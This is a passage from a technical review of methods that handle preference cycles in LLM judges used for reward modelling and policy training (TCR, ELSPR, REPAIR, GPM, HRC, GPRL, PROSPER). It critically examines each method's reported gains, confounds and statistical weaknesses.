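If the choice is arbitrary, TCR finds the error a third of the time. In another third, it gives C the highest reward, although C is the worst of the three. On average, A, B and C get equal rewards, as they do with win rates, but the individual rewards are noisier. TCR can therefore add information only when the cycles overlap, as in the five-response example, where every cycle includes the verdict for E over B.

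### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related group-relative algorithm. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times. Win rates and Elo ratings both leave the cycles in place:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Win rates | Elo | TCR |
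|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Arena-Hard | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MT-Bench first turn | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 8.06 ± 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, MT-Bench second turn | 6.74 ± 0.11 | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 6.79 ± 0.11 | 7.54 ± 0.34 |
| Qwen3-14B, WritingBench | 7.95 ± 0.02 | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.32 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
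| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench first turn | 6.58 ± 0.06 | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.31 ± 0.10 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench second turn | 5.64 ± 0.08 | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 6.63 ± 0.22 | 6.79 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, WritingBench | 7.65 ± 0.01 | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.19 ± 0.07 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

TCR beats win rates in seven of the eight rows. On Arena-Hard, however, the gains could be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to 2.8 points for Qwen3-14B and from −0.7 to 1.9 for Qwen3-8B.

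The gains on the first turn of MT-Bench are too large for variation between runs to explain. But Elo achieves more than half of each gain without removing any verdicts. It also ranks the responses in a group in nearly the same order as win rates do, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to cycles.

TCR's best result is on coding. The Arena-Hard score is an average of three parts, and for Qwen3-14B the whole gain comes from the coding part, where TCR scored 53.2, compared with 49.0 for win rates. The two methods were within half a point on mathematics and writing. Qwen3-8B also improved most on coding, by 2.1 points. This may be because coding answers are more likely to have a true ranking, so a cycle among them is more likely to be a mistake. But then mathematics should have improved too, and Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell by a point.

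### Is the gain due to removing cycles?

Liu and colleagues also tried dropping a random verdict from each cycle until no cycles remained. Qwen3-14B then scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard, the same as with win rates. Removing cycles therefore didn't improve training by itself, and any benefit must depend on which verdicts the developer drops.

HodgeRank, which splits preferences into a ranking and a cyclic remainder, scored 52.5. When the judge compares every pair, the version in this test gives each response its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. After GRPO normalises these rewards, they are identical to those from win rates that count a tie as half a win. HodgeRank and the win-rate method should therefore train almost the same model, but their scores differ by 0.9 points. Unless the handling of ties has a large effect, that difference is due to chance, and TCR's lead of 1.3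 points is not much larger.

TCR also has no effect on most groups. If a group contains no cycle, TCR drops nothing and gives the same rewards as HodgeRank. The judge produced a cycle on 6.7% of RewardBench 2 prompts, with four responses per prompt. If cycles were equally common in training, TCR would change the rewards for about one group in 15, though larger groups or closer responses would raise this share.

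Bigger groups should therefore give TCR more to correct. The researchers tested groups of four to seven responses with Qwen3-8B, and TCR beat win rates at every size. They report that its lead varied, but not that it grew with group size. Both methods did best with six responses.

TCR also did better than win rates with each of three judges. In an earlier version of the paper, the average lead was 1.3 points. The largest lead, 2.27 points, was with Qwen3-14B, described there as one of the less capable judges. A weaker judge probably makes more random errors, so the larger lead supports the method. However, the earlier version lists the trained model as Qwen3-14B, and the current version lists it as Qwen3-8B.

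### Which prompt produced the main results?

Liu and colleagues say their main results use the judging prompt P2, but those results don't match the P2 scores in their separate comparison of four prompts. Win rates score 51.6 in the main table, but in the comparison they score 50.6 with P2 and 51.6 with P4. Elo's 52.0 in the main table is its score with P4, and TCR's 52.9 is its score with P5. In each case, the main table shows the method's best score across the four prompts. Liu and colleagues don't explain this.

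The earlier version of the paper, which calls the method deconflicted graph rewards, has the same pattern. Its main scores are 51.4 for win rates, 51.8 for Elo and 52.7 for the new method, again the best of four in each case:

| Prompt | CIR | Judge's accuracy | Win rates | Elo | New method | Lead over win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
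| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 1.5 |
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 0.6 |

Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to inflate every method's result, and it means the main table compares methods trained with different judging prompts. Comparing methods trained with the same prompt is fairer, and the new method still scores higher in all four of those comparisons, by about 1 point on average. This is better evidence than the main table, although the paper doesn't report the spread of these scores.

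### Do judges with more cycles train worse models?

The same four prompts are the main evidence that cycles harm training. Across them, CIR has a correlation of −0.38 with the Arena-Hard score from win rates and −0.60 with the score from Elo, but almost no correlation with the new method's score (−0.06). Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that cycles hurt the older methods but not theirs. In the earlier version, they even conclude that consistency matters more than accuracy.

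Four prompts are too few to support that conclusion. A correlation across four data points has to be stronger than 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The judge's accuracy also correlates negatively with the scores from win rates (−0.22) and from Elo (−0.43). Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a more accurate judge trains a worse model. CIR and accuracy rise almost together across the four prompts, so their effects can't be separated with this data.

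P3 and P4 make a better comparison because they list the same criteria and differ mainly in how they treat ties. P3 instructs the judge to try hard to find a winner, while P4 instructs it to declare a tie whenever it has any doubt. With win rates, P4 led to a score 1.4 points higher than P3 did, although the judge was less accurate. That difference is again close to the variation between runs, but letting a judge declare ties on close pairs might help as much as removing cycles afterwards, and it only requires rewording the prompt.

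### Cleaning the data that judges learn from

Developers can also remove cycles earlier, from the comparisons they use to train a judge. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' responses to AlpacaEval questions, showing it each pair in both orders. They then applied a filter called ELSPR, which ranks the responses within each cyclic component by their number of wins in the whole graph, counting a tie as a win for both sides. Within each component, it keeps only the judgments that agree with this ranking. It leaves judgments between components untouched. The filter dropped about 20% of the data.

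The researchers used the remaining judgments to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, and tested it on responses from seven other models. The share of responses in cyclic components was 50.50%, compared with 64.28% for judges trained on all the data. The drop came from which judgments were removed rather than how many. When the test used the same questions as the training data, the share was about 47% with ELSPR, but 60% both with all the data and after dropping a random 20% of it.

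Some of this improvement probably comes from less position bias. If Qwen2.5-Max changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, its two judgments conflict and ELSPR can keep at most one. The filter therefore removes many order-dependent judgments even where there is no strict cycle. The measure also counts changed verdicts as two-way arrows, so a judge whose verdicts depend less on order will score better even if it produces as many strict cycles.

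Agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, a difference of about four of the roughly 650 questions in the human data. Yu and colleagues didn't use the new judge to train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether cleaner training data for judges leads to better models.

REPAIR, from *Aligning with Logic*, rewrites the data instead of only deleting from it. It scores each response by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appeared in. It then ranks the responses by score, replaces the original verdicts with the ones the ranking implies, and adds verdicts for pairs that were never compared.

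The researchers tested it on people's comparisons of summaries. These were already consistent, with no cycle in 98.4% of sets of five, so the researchers reversed a random 10% of the labels. This lowered the share to 87.6%. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the damaged data and on two repaired versions:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders |
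|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Damaged labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Repaired with REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Repaired, plus reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% |

Reversed questions ask which summary is worse, rather than which is better. Adding them raised the share of compatible answers to the two kinds of question from about 61% to 88%, but didn't improve the other measures.

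This test should have favoured REPAIR, because the researchers had introduced the errors at random and the repaired data contained about twice as many comparisons. Even so, the judge trained on the repaired data was more consistent but agreed with people no more often. This may be because training already averages out random errors. The judge trained on damaged labels produced fewer cycles than the labels contained, even though it compared every pair and the labels covered only some.

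A consistent judge can still be useful for some tasks. *Aligning with Logic* tested five judges with an algorithm that relies on transitivity to sort summaries without comparing every pair. Phi-3-mini ranked the summaries slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which the paper attributes to Phi-3-mini's greater transitivity, although its accuracy on single pairs, measured by agreement with people, was slightly lower. But Mistral-7B, the second most transitive of the five, produced the worst ranking and was the least accurate on single pairs. Except between Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, the judge that was more accurate on single pairs produced the better ranking.

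### Adding information from outside the graph

A developer can't tell from a cycle of three alone which verdict is wrong, but asking more judges might help. The developer can ask several judges about each pair, add up their votes, and break each cycle by dropping the verdict with the narrowest majority. Suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A by only two votes to one. The developer drops the verdict for C over A and gets the ranking A, B, C.

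Pooling verdicts from three judges triples the number of calls. Comparing eight responses in both orders takes 168 calls per prompt instead of 56. Pooling can also create cycles that no single judge had, just as consistent rankings on separate prompts can combine into a cycle among models. With three judges and three responses, every majority in such a cycle is two to one, so the vote counts can't help decide which verdict to drop. And if all the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, pooling their votes only makes the biased verdicts look more certain.

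Human checks can correct shared biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI reduced 40 million preference pairs to 26 million for training reward models. In the first stage, people labelled a small set under strict rules, which included checking facts with a search engine and having code run to see whether it worked. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The developers trained a reward model on these labels, then collected more pairs like the human-labelled ones it got wrong. They repeated this eight times and gathered about a million pairs.

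In the second stage, the developers processed the rest of the data without further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage predicted a pair's existing label with high confidence, they kept the pair unchanged. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, to help select pairs.

None of these steps checks for cycles directly, but pairs whose labels all match one reward model's scores can't form a cycle, because the model gives each response a single score. The pairs that language models relabelled could still form cycles.

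The resulting reward models scored very well on tests of whether they prefer the right response. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the gains to the amount and quality of the data. The gains can't be attributed to consistency in particular, because the curation also corrected wrong labels that were consistent with a ranking.

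### Valid cycles and consistent errors

The main objection to removing cycles is that some of them may be valid. Liu and colleagues concede that TCR can discard valid verdicts when responses are good in different ways. In the example of the three answers about the sky, win rates give every answer a reward of zero, which is a fair summary. TCR has to drop one of the verdicts. If it drops the verdict that C beats A, the rewards become 1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C, and training moves towards the textbook prose of A for no good reason.

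The harm this does depends on how the program breaks ties. If it follows the order in which the policy wrote the responses, a different type of response will benefit each time, and the effect is mostly noise. If it favours one type, for example by listing the longest responses first, training will push the policy steadily toward that type.

Filters also can't detect errors that are consistent with each other, such as those of a judge that always prefers the longer response. If the judge is strongly biased but sometimes chooses correctly despite the bias, a filter can make things worse. Suppose A to E in the five-response example are ordered from longest to shortest, and E is the best answer. The judge prefers the longer response in nine of the ten pairs and correctly prefers E in the other. That correct verdict creates the cycles, and TCR deletes it.

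Gupta and Kumar provide a direct test of whether repairing cycles brings a judge closer to human opinion. They ranked eight summarisation systems by coherence, first by win rate and then with an exact search for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's correlation, rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two:

| Judge | Win rate | Exact repair |
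|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Each change amounts to a single pair of systems out of 28. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are too rare for repair to change the overall ranking. The result is weaker evidence about group-relative training, where rewards depend on the ranking for each prompt and a few badly contradictory groups can't average out.

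Mistral-Small-3.1 put only 15 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people did, barely more than chance, both with and without repair. It had the most cyclic triples on coherence, so repair should have helped it the most. Most of its disagreement with people must have come from something other than cycles.

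## Do methods that keep the cycles train better models?

Some of these methods train better models, but little of the improvement clearly comes from handling cycles. When researchers changed only the model that supplies the preferences, the trained policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval changed by between −4.5 and +2.9 points. The methods with the largest published gains also changed other things, such as the kind of judge or the way rewards were normalised.

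### Preferences as positions on a plane

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector instead. In the smallest version of their general preference model (GPM), the vector has two numbers, so each response is a point on a plane. The score for response 1 over response 2 is

score = *x*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁*x*₂.

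The Bradley-Terry formula then turns this score into a win probability, with the score in place of *a* − *b*.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score but keeps its magnitude, a property called skew-symmetry. The two win probabilities therefore add up to one, and the model has no position bias of its own.

GPM keeps every vector at length 1, so the points lie on a circle and the score is the sine of the angle from the first response anticlockwise to the second. A response beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses placed 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle:

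| Response | Position | Score over the next response |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | over B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | over C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 |

A score of 0.87 corresponds to a win probability of 70%. GPM also learns a multiplier for each prompt, and a multiplier of 1.6 raises these win probabilities to 80%, which gives the cycle from the earlier sections.

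The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the responses lie on a straight line instead of a circle. If each response sits at (strength, 1), the score for a pair of responses is the difference between their strengths.

Larger versions of GPM use several planes and add up their scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with enough planes, GPM can represent any set of preferences among a finite number of responses. GPM also takes little compute, because the language model reads each response once and the responses are then compared with simple arithmetic. A group of 16 responses takes 16 readings instead of 120 pairwise comparisons by the model.

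To test GPM on cycles, the researchers built four sets of cyclic preferences from the ratings in UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any single ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 66.7%. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result shows that GPM can store a cycle, but not that it can predict one on a new prompt.

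GPM also did better on RewardBench, where a version with 2 billion parameters scored 82.3% and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 74.9%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, GPM scored 81.0% and the Bradley-Terry model 79.8%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from a poorly trained baseline. RewardBench has only two responses per prompt, so it can't test how well GPM handles cycles.

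### Longer answers instead of better ones

A fair test of GPM in training changes the preference model and leaves everything else alone. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports four such comparisons, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two use SPPO, a method that repeatedly trains the policy on its win rates against its own latest responses, and two use GPO, which replaces the win rates with GPM-style scores. These are the AlpacaEval results after three rounds:

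| Method and size of preference model | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, GPM | Corrected for length, Bradley-Terry | Corrected for length, GPM | Change in length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | +17% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | +22% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | +20% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | +65% |

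The paper emphasises the plain win rate, which GPM improved every time. But GPM also made the answers longer every time, and the win rate corrected for length fell. GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the answers, tends to favour long ones, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the extra length.

### A separate score for the ranking

Huang and colleagues argue that GPM mixes up a general ranking with the cycles within it. A single plane can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. That response would have to be less than half a turn behind each member, which is impossible because the members are spread all the way around the circle.

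Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) gives each response both a score and a vector:

HRC score = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) + GPM score,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are ordinary rewards. The GPM score has a fixed maximum, so a response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle.

Two planes also solve the problem without a separate reward. The first can represent the cycle, while the second puts all the cycle's members at one point and the better response a quarter turn behind them. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle to which no better response can be added. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it fixes the positions of the cycle's members in advance. Their own two-plane construction works for a cycle of any length.

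Huang and colleagues tested which model learns such preferences more easily, using data built from UltraFeedback. They chose three responses so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, then added a fourth response that beat the other three on all these qualities. This gives six preferences, three of them in the cycle. HRC and GPM with two planes both first learned to recognise the best response, which brought their accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle.

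The researchers created these cycles themselves by comparing different pairs on different qualities, so the test doesn't show how much HRC helps with a real judge's preferences.

HRC's lead on RewardBench 2 was small. With 2 billion parameters, HRC scored 57.6%, GPM 56.4% and a Bradley-Terry model 55.9%. With 8 billion, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight HRC's results on questions with several correct answers, but the percentages imply 102 test items, and the 8-billion-parameter HRC got one more right than the other two models. Removing parts of HRC changed its average score by up to 1.1 points and sometimes raised it, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence that HRC is better.

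### Does the cyclic part help in training?

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each preference model. They also tested a dynamic version of SPPO (DSPPO), which changes the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. In each cell, the first figure is for a 2-billion-parameter preference model and the second for one with 8 billion:

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
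|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same training method and differ only in HRC's cyclic part. HRC scored higher on all six measures. Its lead was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena-Hard with the smaller preference model, but only 0.1 and 0.9 with the larger one. A small preference model may benefit more from the extra flexibility.

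DSPPO did better still on most measures, but it gives the cyclic part less weight. In round *t*, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√*t* and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√*t*:

| Round | Weight of the ranking part | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The first round therefore happens to test dropping the cyclic part. In that round, DSPPO beat ordinary SPPO with HRC on four of the six measures, but it also doubled the ranking part, which could explain the difference. The reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, lowered the final AlpacaEval score from 41.90 to 38.66, while constant weights gave 40.62.

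HRC's cyclic part may not be purely cyclic either. Its vectors would have to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). When the average isn't zero, some responses can have higher average scores than others within the "cyclic" part, so it can also contain some of the ranking. This may explain why starting with that part alone still improved the policy.

### General preference reinforcement learning

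Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use GPM in group-relative training. Their method, GPRL, works in four steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and GPM places each one on three planes.
2. On each plane, a response gets its average score against the other seven.
3. GPRL normalises these averages separately for each plane, so that no plane dominates because its numbers are larger.
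4. It adds the three results to get the reward.

A controller also checks whether the differences between responses concentrate on one plane. If they do, it reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one quality, such as length.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, GPRL had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 56.51, compared with 41.92 for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. GPRL's answers were also shorter. It scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and on WildBench, a set of real user requests (37.98 against 35.41). On the newer version of Arena-Hard, both methods won so rarely (1.3% against 0.8%) that the result means little.

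Umer and colleagues also tested simpler versions:

| Version | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.92 |
| GPRL with one plane | 44.21 |
| GPRL with two planes | 51.86 |
| GPRL with three planes | 56.51 |
| Three planes, normalised together | 52.34 |
| Three planes, no controller | 52.84 |
| Three planes, no controller, stopped after two epochs instead of three | 55.92 |

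Umer and colleagues treat one plane as equivalent to an ordinary reward, but the example with three vectors shows that one plane is enough for a cycle. Moving from a Bradley-Terry model to one plane gained only 2.3 points, while the second and third planes added 12.3. More planes can represent more complicated cycles, but they also let GPRL balance more qualities against one another.

GPRL's rewards suggest that balancing qualities matters more than keeping the cycles. Step 2 averages each response's scores against the rest of the group. In the example with three vectors, every response has one win and one equal loss, so all three rewards are zero, as they would be with win rates. GPM can represent the cycle, but the average removes it, just as HodgeRank does when it extracts a ranking. If the cycle is slightly uneven, small differences remain, and normalising magnifies them as it does with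 win rates.

The comparison with GRPO may also exaggerate GPRL's lead. Both results come from the third epoch, but GRPO had peaked earlier and then declined. The controller's benefit also depends on when training stops, since stopping after two epochs without it gave almost the same score as the full method.

### When the opponent can choose the criterion

A judge with a checklist gives a separate verdict on each item, and a developer may want a policy that does well on all of them. One approach lets the opponent choose both its responses and the criterion for the comparison. But the minimax theorem, which guarantees that the order of play doesn't matter, then no longer applies.

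Suppose there are only two responses. A always beats B on accuracy, and B always beats A on clarity. The policy writes A with probability *p* and the opponent writes A with probability *q*. The policy's win rates are then

accuracy: ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)
clarity: ½ − ½(*p* − *q*).

If the policy can respond to the opponent, it copies the opponent's mixture and wins 50% of the time on both criteria. If it has to move first, it does best by writing each response half the time. The opponent can then always write A and choose accuracy, so the policy wins only 25% of the time.

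A Blackwell winner is a policy with the best worst case when it moves first. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. In the example, the Blackwell winner is the equal mixture. The self-play methods from the section on minimax winners rely on the result being the same whichever side moves first, so they don't directly find a Blackwell winner.

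An unrestricted opponent can make every policy look bad, and training one is expensive. Zhang and colleagues, in *Back to Blackwell*, therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the opponent close to a reference model. They define the value of a policy as the lowest that an opponent can make

policy's win rate on the chosen criterion + β × KL(opponent, reference).

A maximum entropy Blackwell winner is a policy with the highest value, which means only that its worst case is as good as possible. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe it as preferred to all nearby policies on every criterion. In the example, no policy can guarantee winning even half the comparisons on both criteria.

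### From three players to one

This game has three players: the policy, the opponent and whoever chooses the criterion. The training algorithm, PROSPER, needs to train only the policy:

1. **Replace the opponent with a formula.** Because of the penalty, its best reply is to write each response with a probability proportional to (reference probability) × exp(−policy's win rate against that response / β). It favours responses that the policy rarely beats.
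2. **Check each criterion.** Mixing criteria never helps the opponent, so PROSPER calculates the value for each checklist item separately and picks the lowest.
3. **Update the policy.** For each response, PROSPER calculates a win rate on that item against the opponent from step 1. It then adjusts the policy so that the change in the log of two responses' probability ratio matches the difference in their win rates, times the step size.

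In the example, suppose the policy writes A 90% of the time, the reference model writes each response equally often, and β is 0.5. The policy's value is 0.64 on accuracy and 0.24 on clarity, so PROSPER uses clarity to update the policy. The opponent writes B 73% of the time. Against this opponent, B wins 63% of comparisons on clarity and A wins 13%, so the update makes B more likely.

Because the opponent is a formula, the value depends only on the policy, and the objective stays the same throughout training. Preference cycles therefore don't keep changing the objective, as they can in self-play. The value is also concave in the policy, so any local maximum is a global one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each update is accurate, a long enough run produces at least one policy whose value is close to the best possible, though it may not be the last policy.

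Because PROSPER uses the worst case and treats all checklist items as equally important, a minor item about formatting can determine the update as easily as one about accuracy. PROSPER may also pick an item only because the judge made an error on it.

### PROSPER's results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs with Qwen3-14B as the judge. They compared PROSPER with reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). In RLCF, a judge scores each response separately on every checklist item and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores, so the rewards can't form a cycle.

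They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. In the single-judgment version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one verdict. In the fixed-opponent version, the opponent is always the reference model.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
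| PROSPER, single judgment | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER beat RLCF by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 2.2 after correction for style. The gap on AlpacaEval was much larger. The RLCF model in the table is the researchers' own version, which they describe as comparable to the released model. The two are comparable on most measures, but the released model scored 28.1 on AlpacaEval after correction for length, almost 11 points higher than the researchers' version.

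### How much of the gain comes from handling cycles?

The comparison between PROSPER and RLCF can't show whether keeping the cycles trains better models. Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser for both methods, so the optimiser can't explain any difference in results. But PROSPER's judge compares responses in pairs while RLCF's scores them separately, and the two methods also combine the checklist items differently.

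PROSPER also needs many judgments. The researchers collected ten for each pair of responses, five in each order. This took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs per epoch, while updating the policy took about three hours on eight GPUs. Some of PROSPER's advantage may come from averaging out the judge's errors over so many judgments.

The fixed-opponent version is a better baseline because it uses the same optimiser, checklist items and method of selecting pairs, but avoids cycles by keeping the opponent fixed. Letting the opponent adapt added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on AlpacaEval after correction for length. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.9 and 1.0 points.

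These gains are the best estimate of what PROSPER's handling of cycles contributes, but they are uncertain. The paper lists one random seed, and the Arena-Hard gains are close to the roughly 1-point variation that Liu and colleagues found between runs of the same method. PROSPER estimates the opponent's reply from only two reference responses per prompt, so the opponent is weak in practice. An opponent that targets weaknesses could also help even if the judge's preferences were fully transitive.

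The single-judgment version tests whether it helps to judge each item separately. Doing so added 5.0 points on Arena-Hard but only 0.1 on AlpacaEval, where the single-judgment version was slightly ahead after correction for length. With the smaller model, it raised the AlpacaEval score much more, from 24.7 to 35.8. Judging items separately reduces cycles, but it also requires more judgments and gives the policy more specific feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of cycles either.

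Pair selection may have contributed too. All versions of PROSPER trained only on the pairs with the largest differences in estimated reward, and the researchers used results on the Arena-Hard benchmark to choose how strictly to filter. Because they also evaluated the final models on Arena-Hard, PROSPER's score there is probably somewhat too high.

None of these studies reports separate results for prompts with and without cycles. The GPM, HRC and GPRL papers all train preference models on versions of a Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, but none reports how often cycles occur in that data. If cycles are rare in it, the extra flexibility must help in some other way.

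No study had people compare the trained models. GPT models judged the responses for the main results, and Zhang and colleagues' additional test used the training judge, which preferred PROSPER's responses to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. Huang and colleagues had one person check 500 of GPT-4o-mini's AlpacaEval verdicts, and that person agreed with 442 of them. This supports using GPT-4o-mini as an evaluator, but it doesn't show that people would notice a difference of one or two points between methods.
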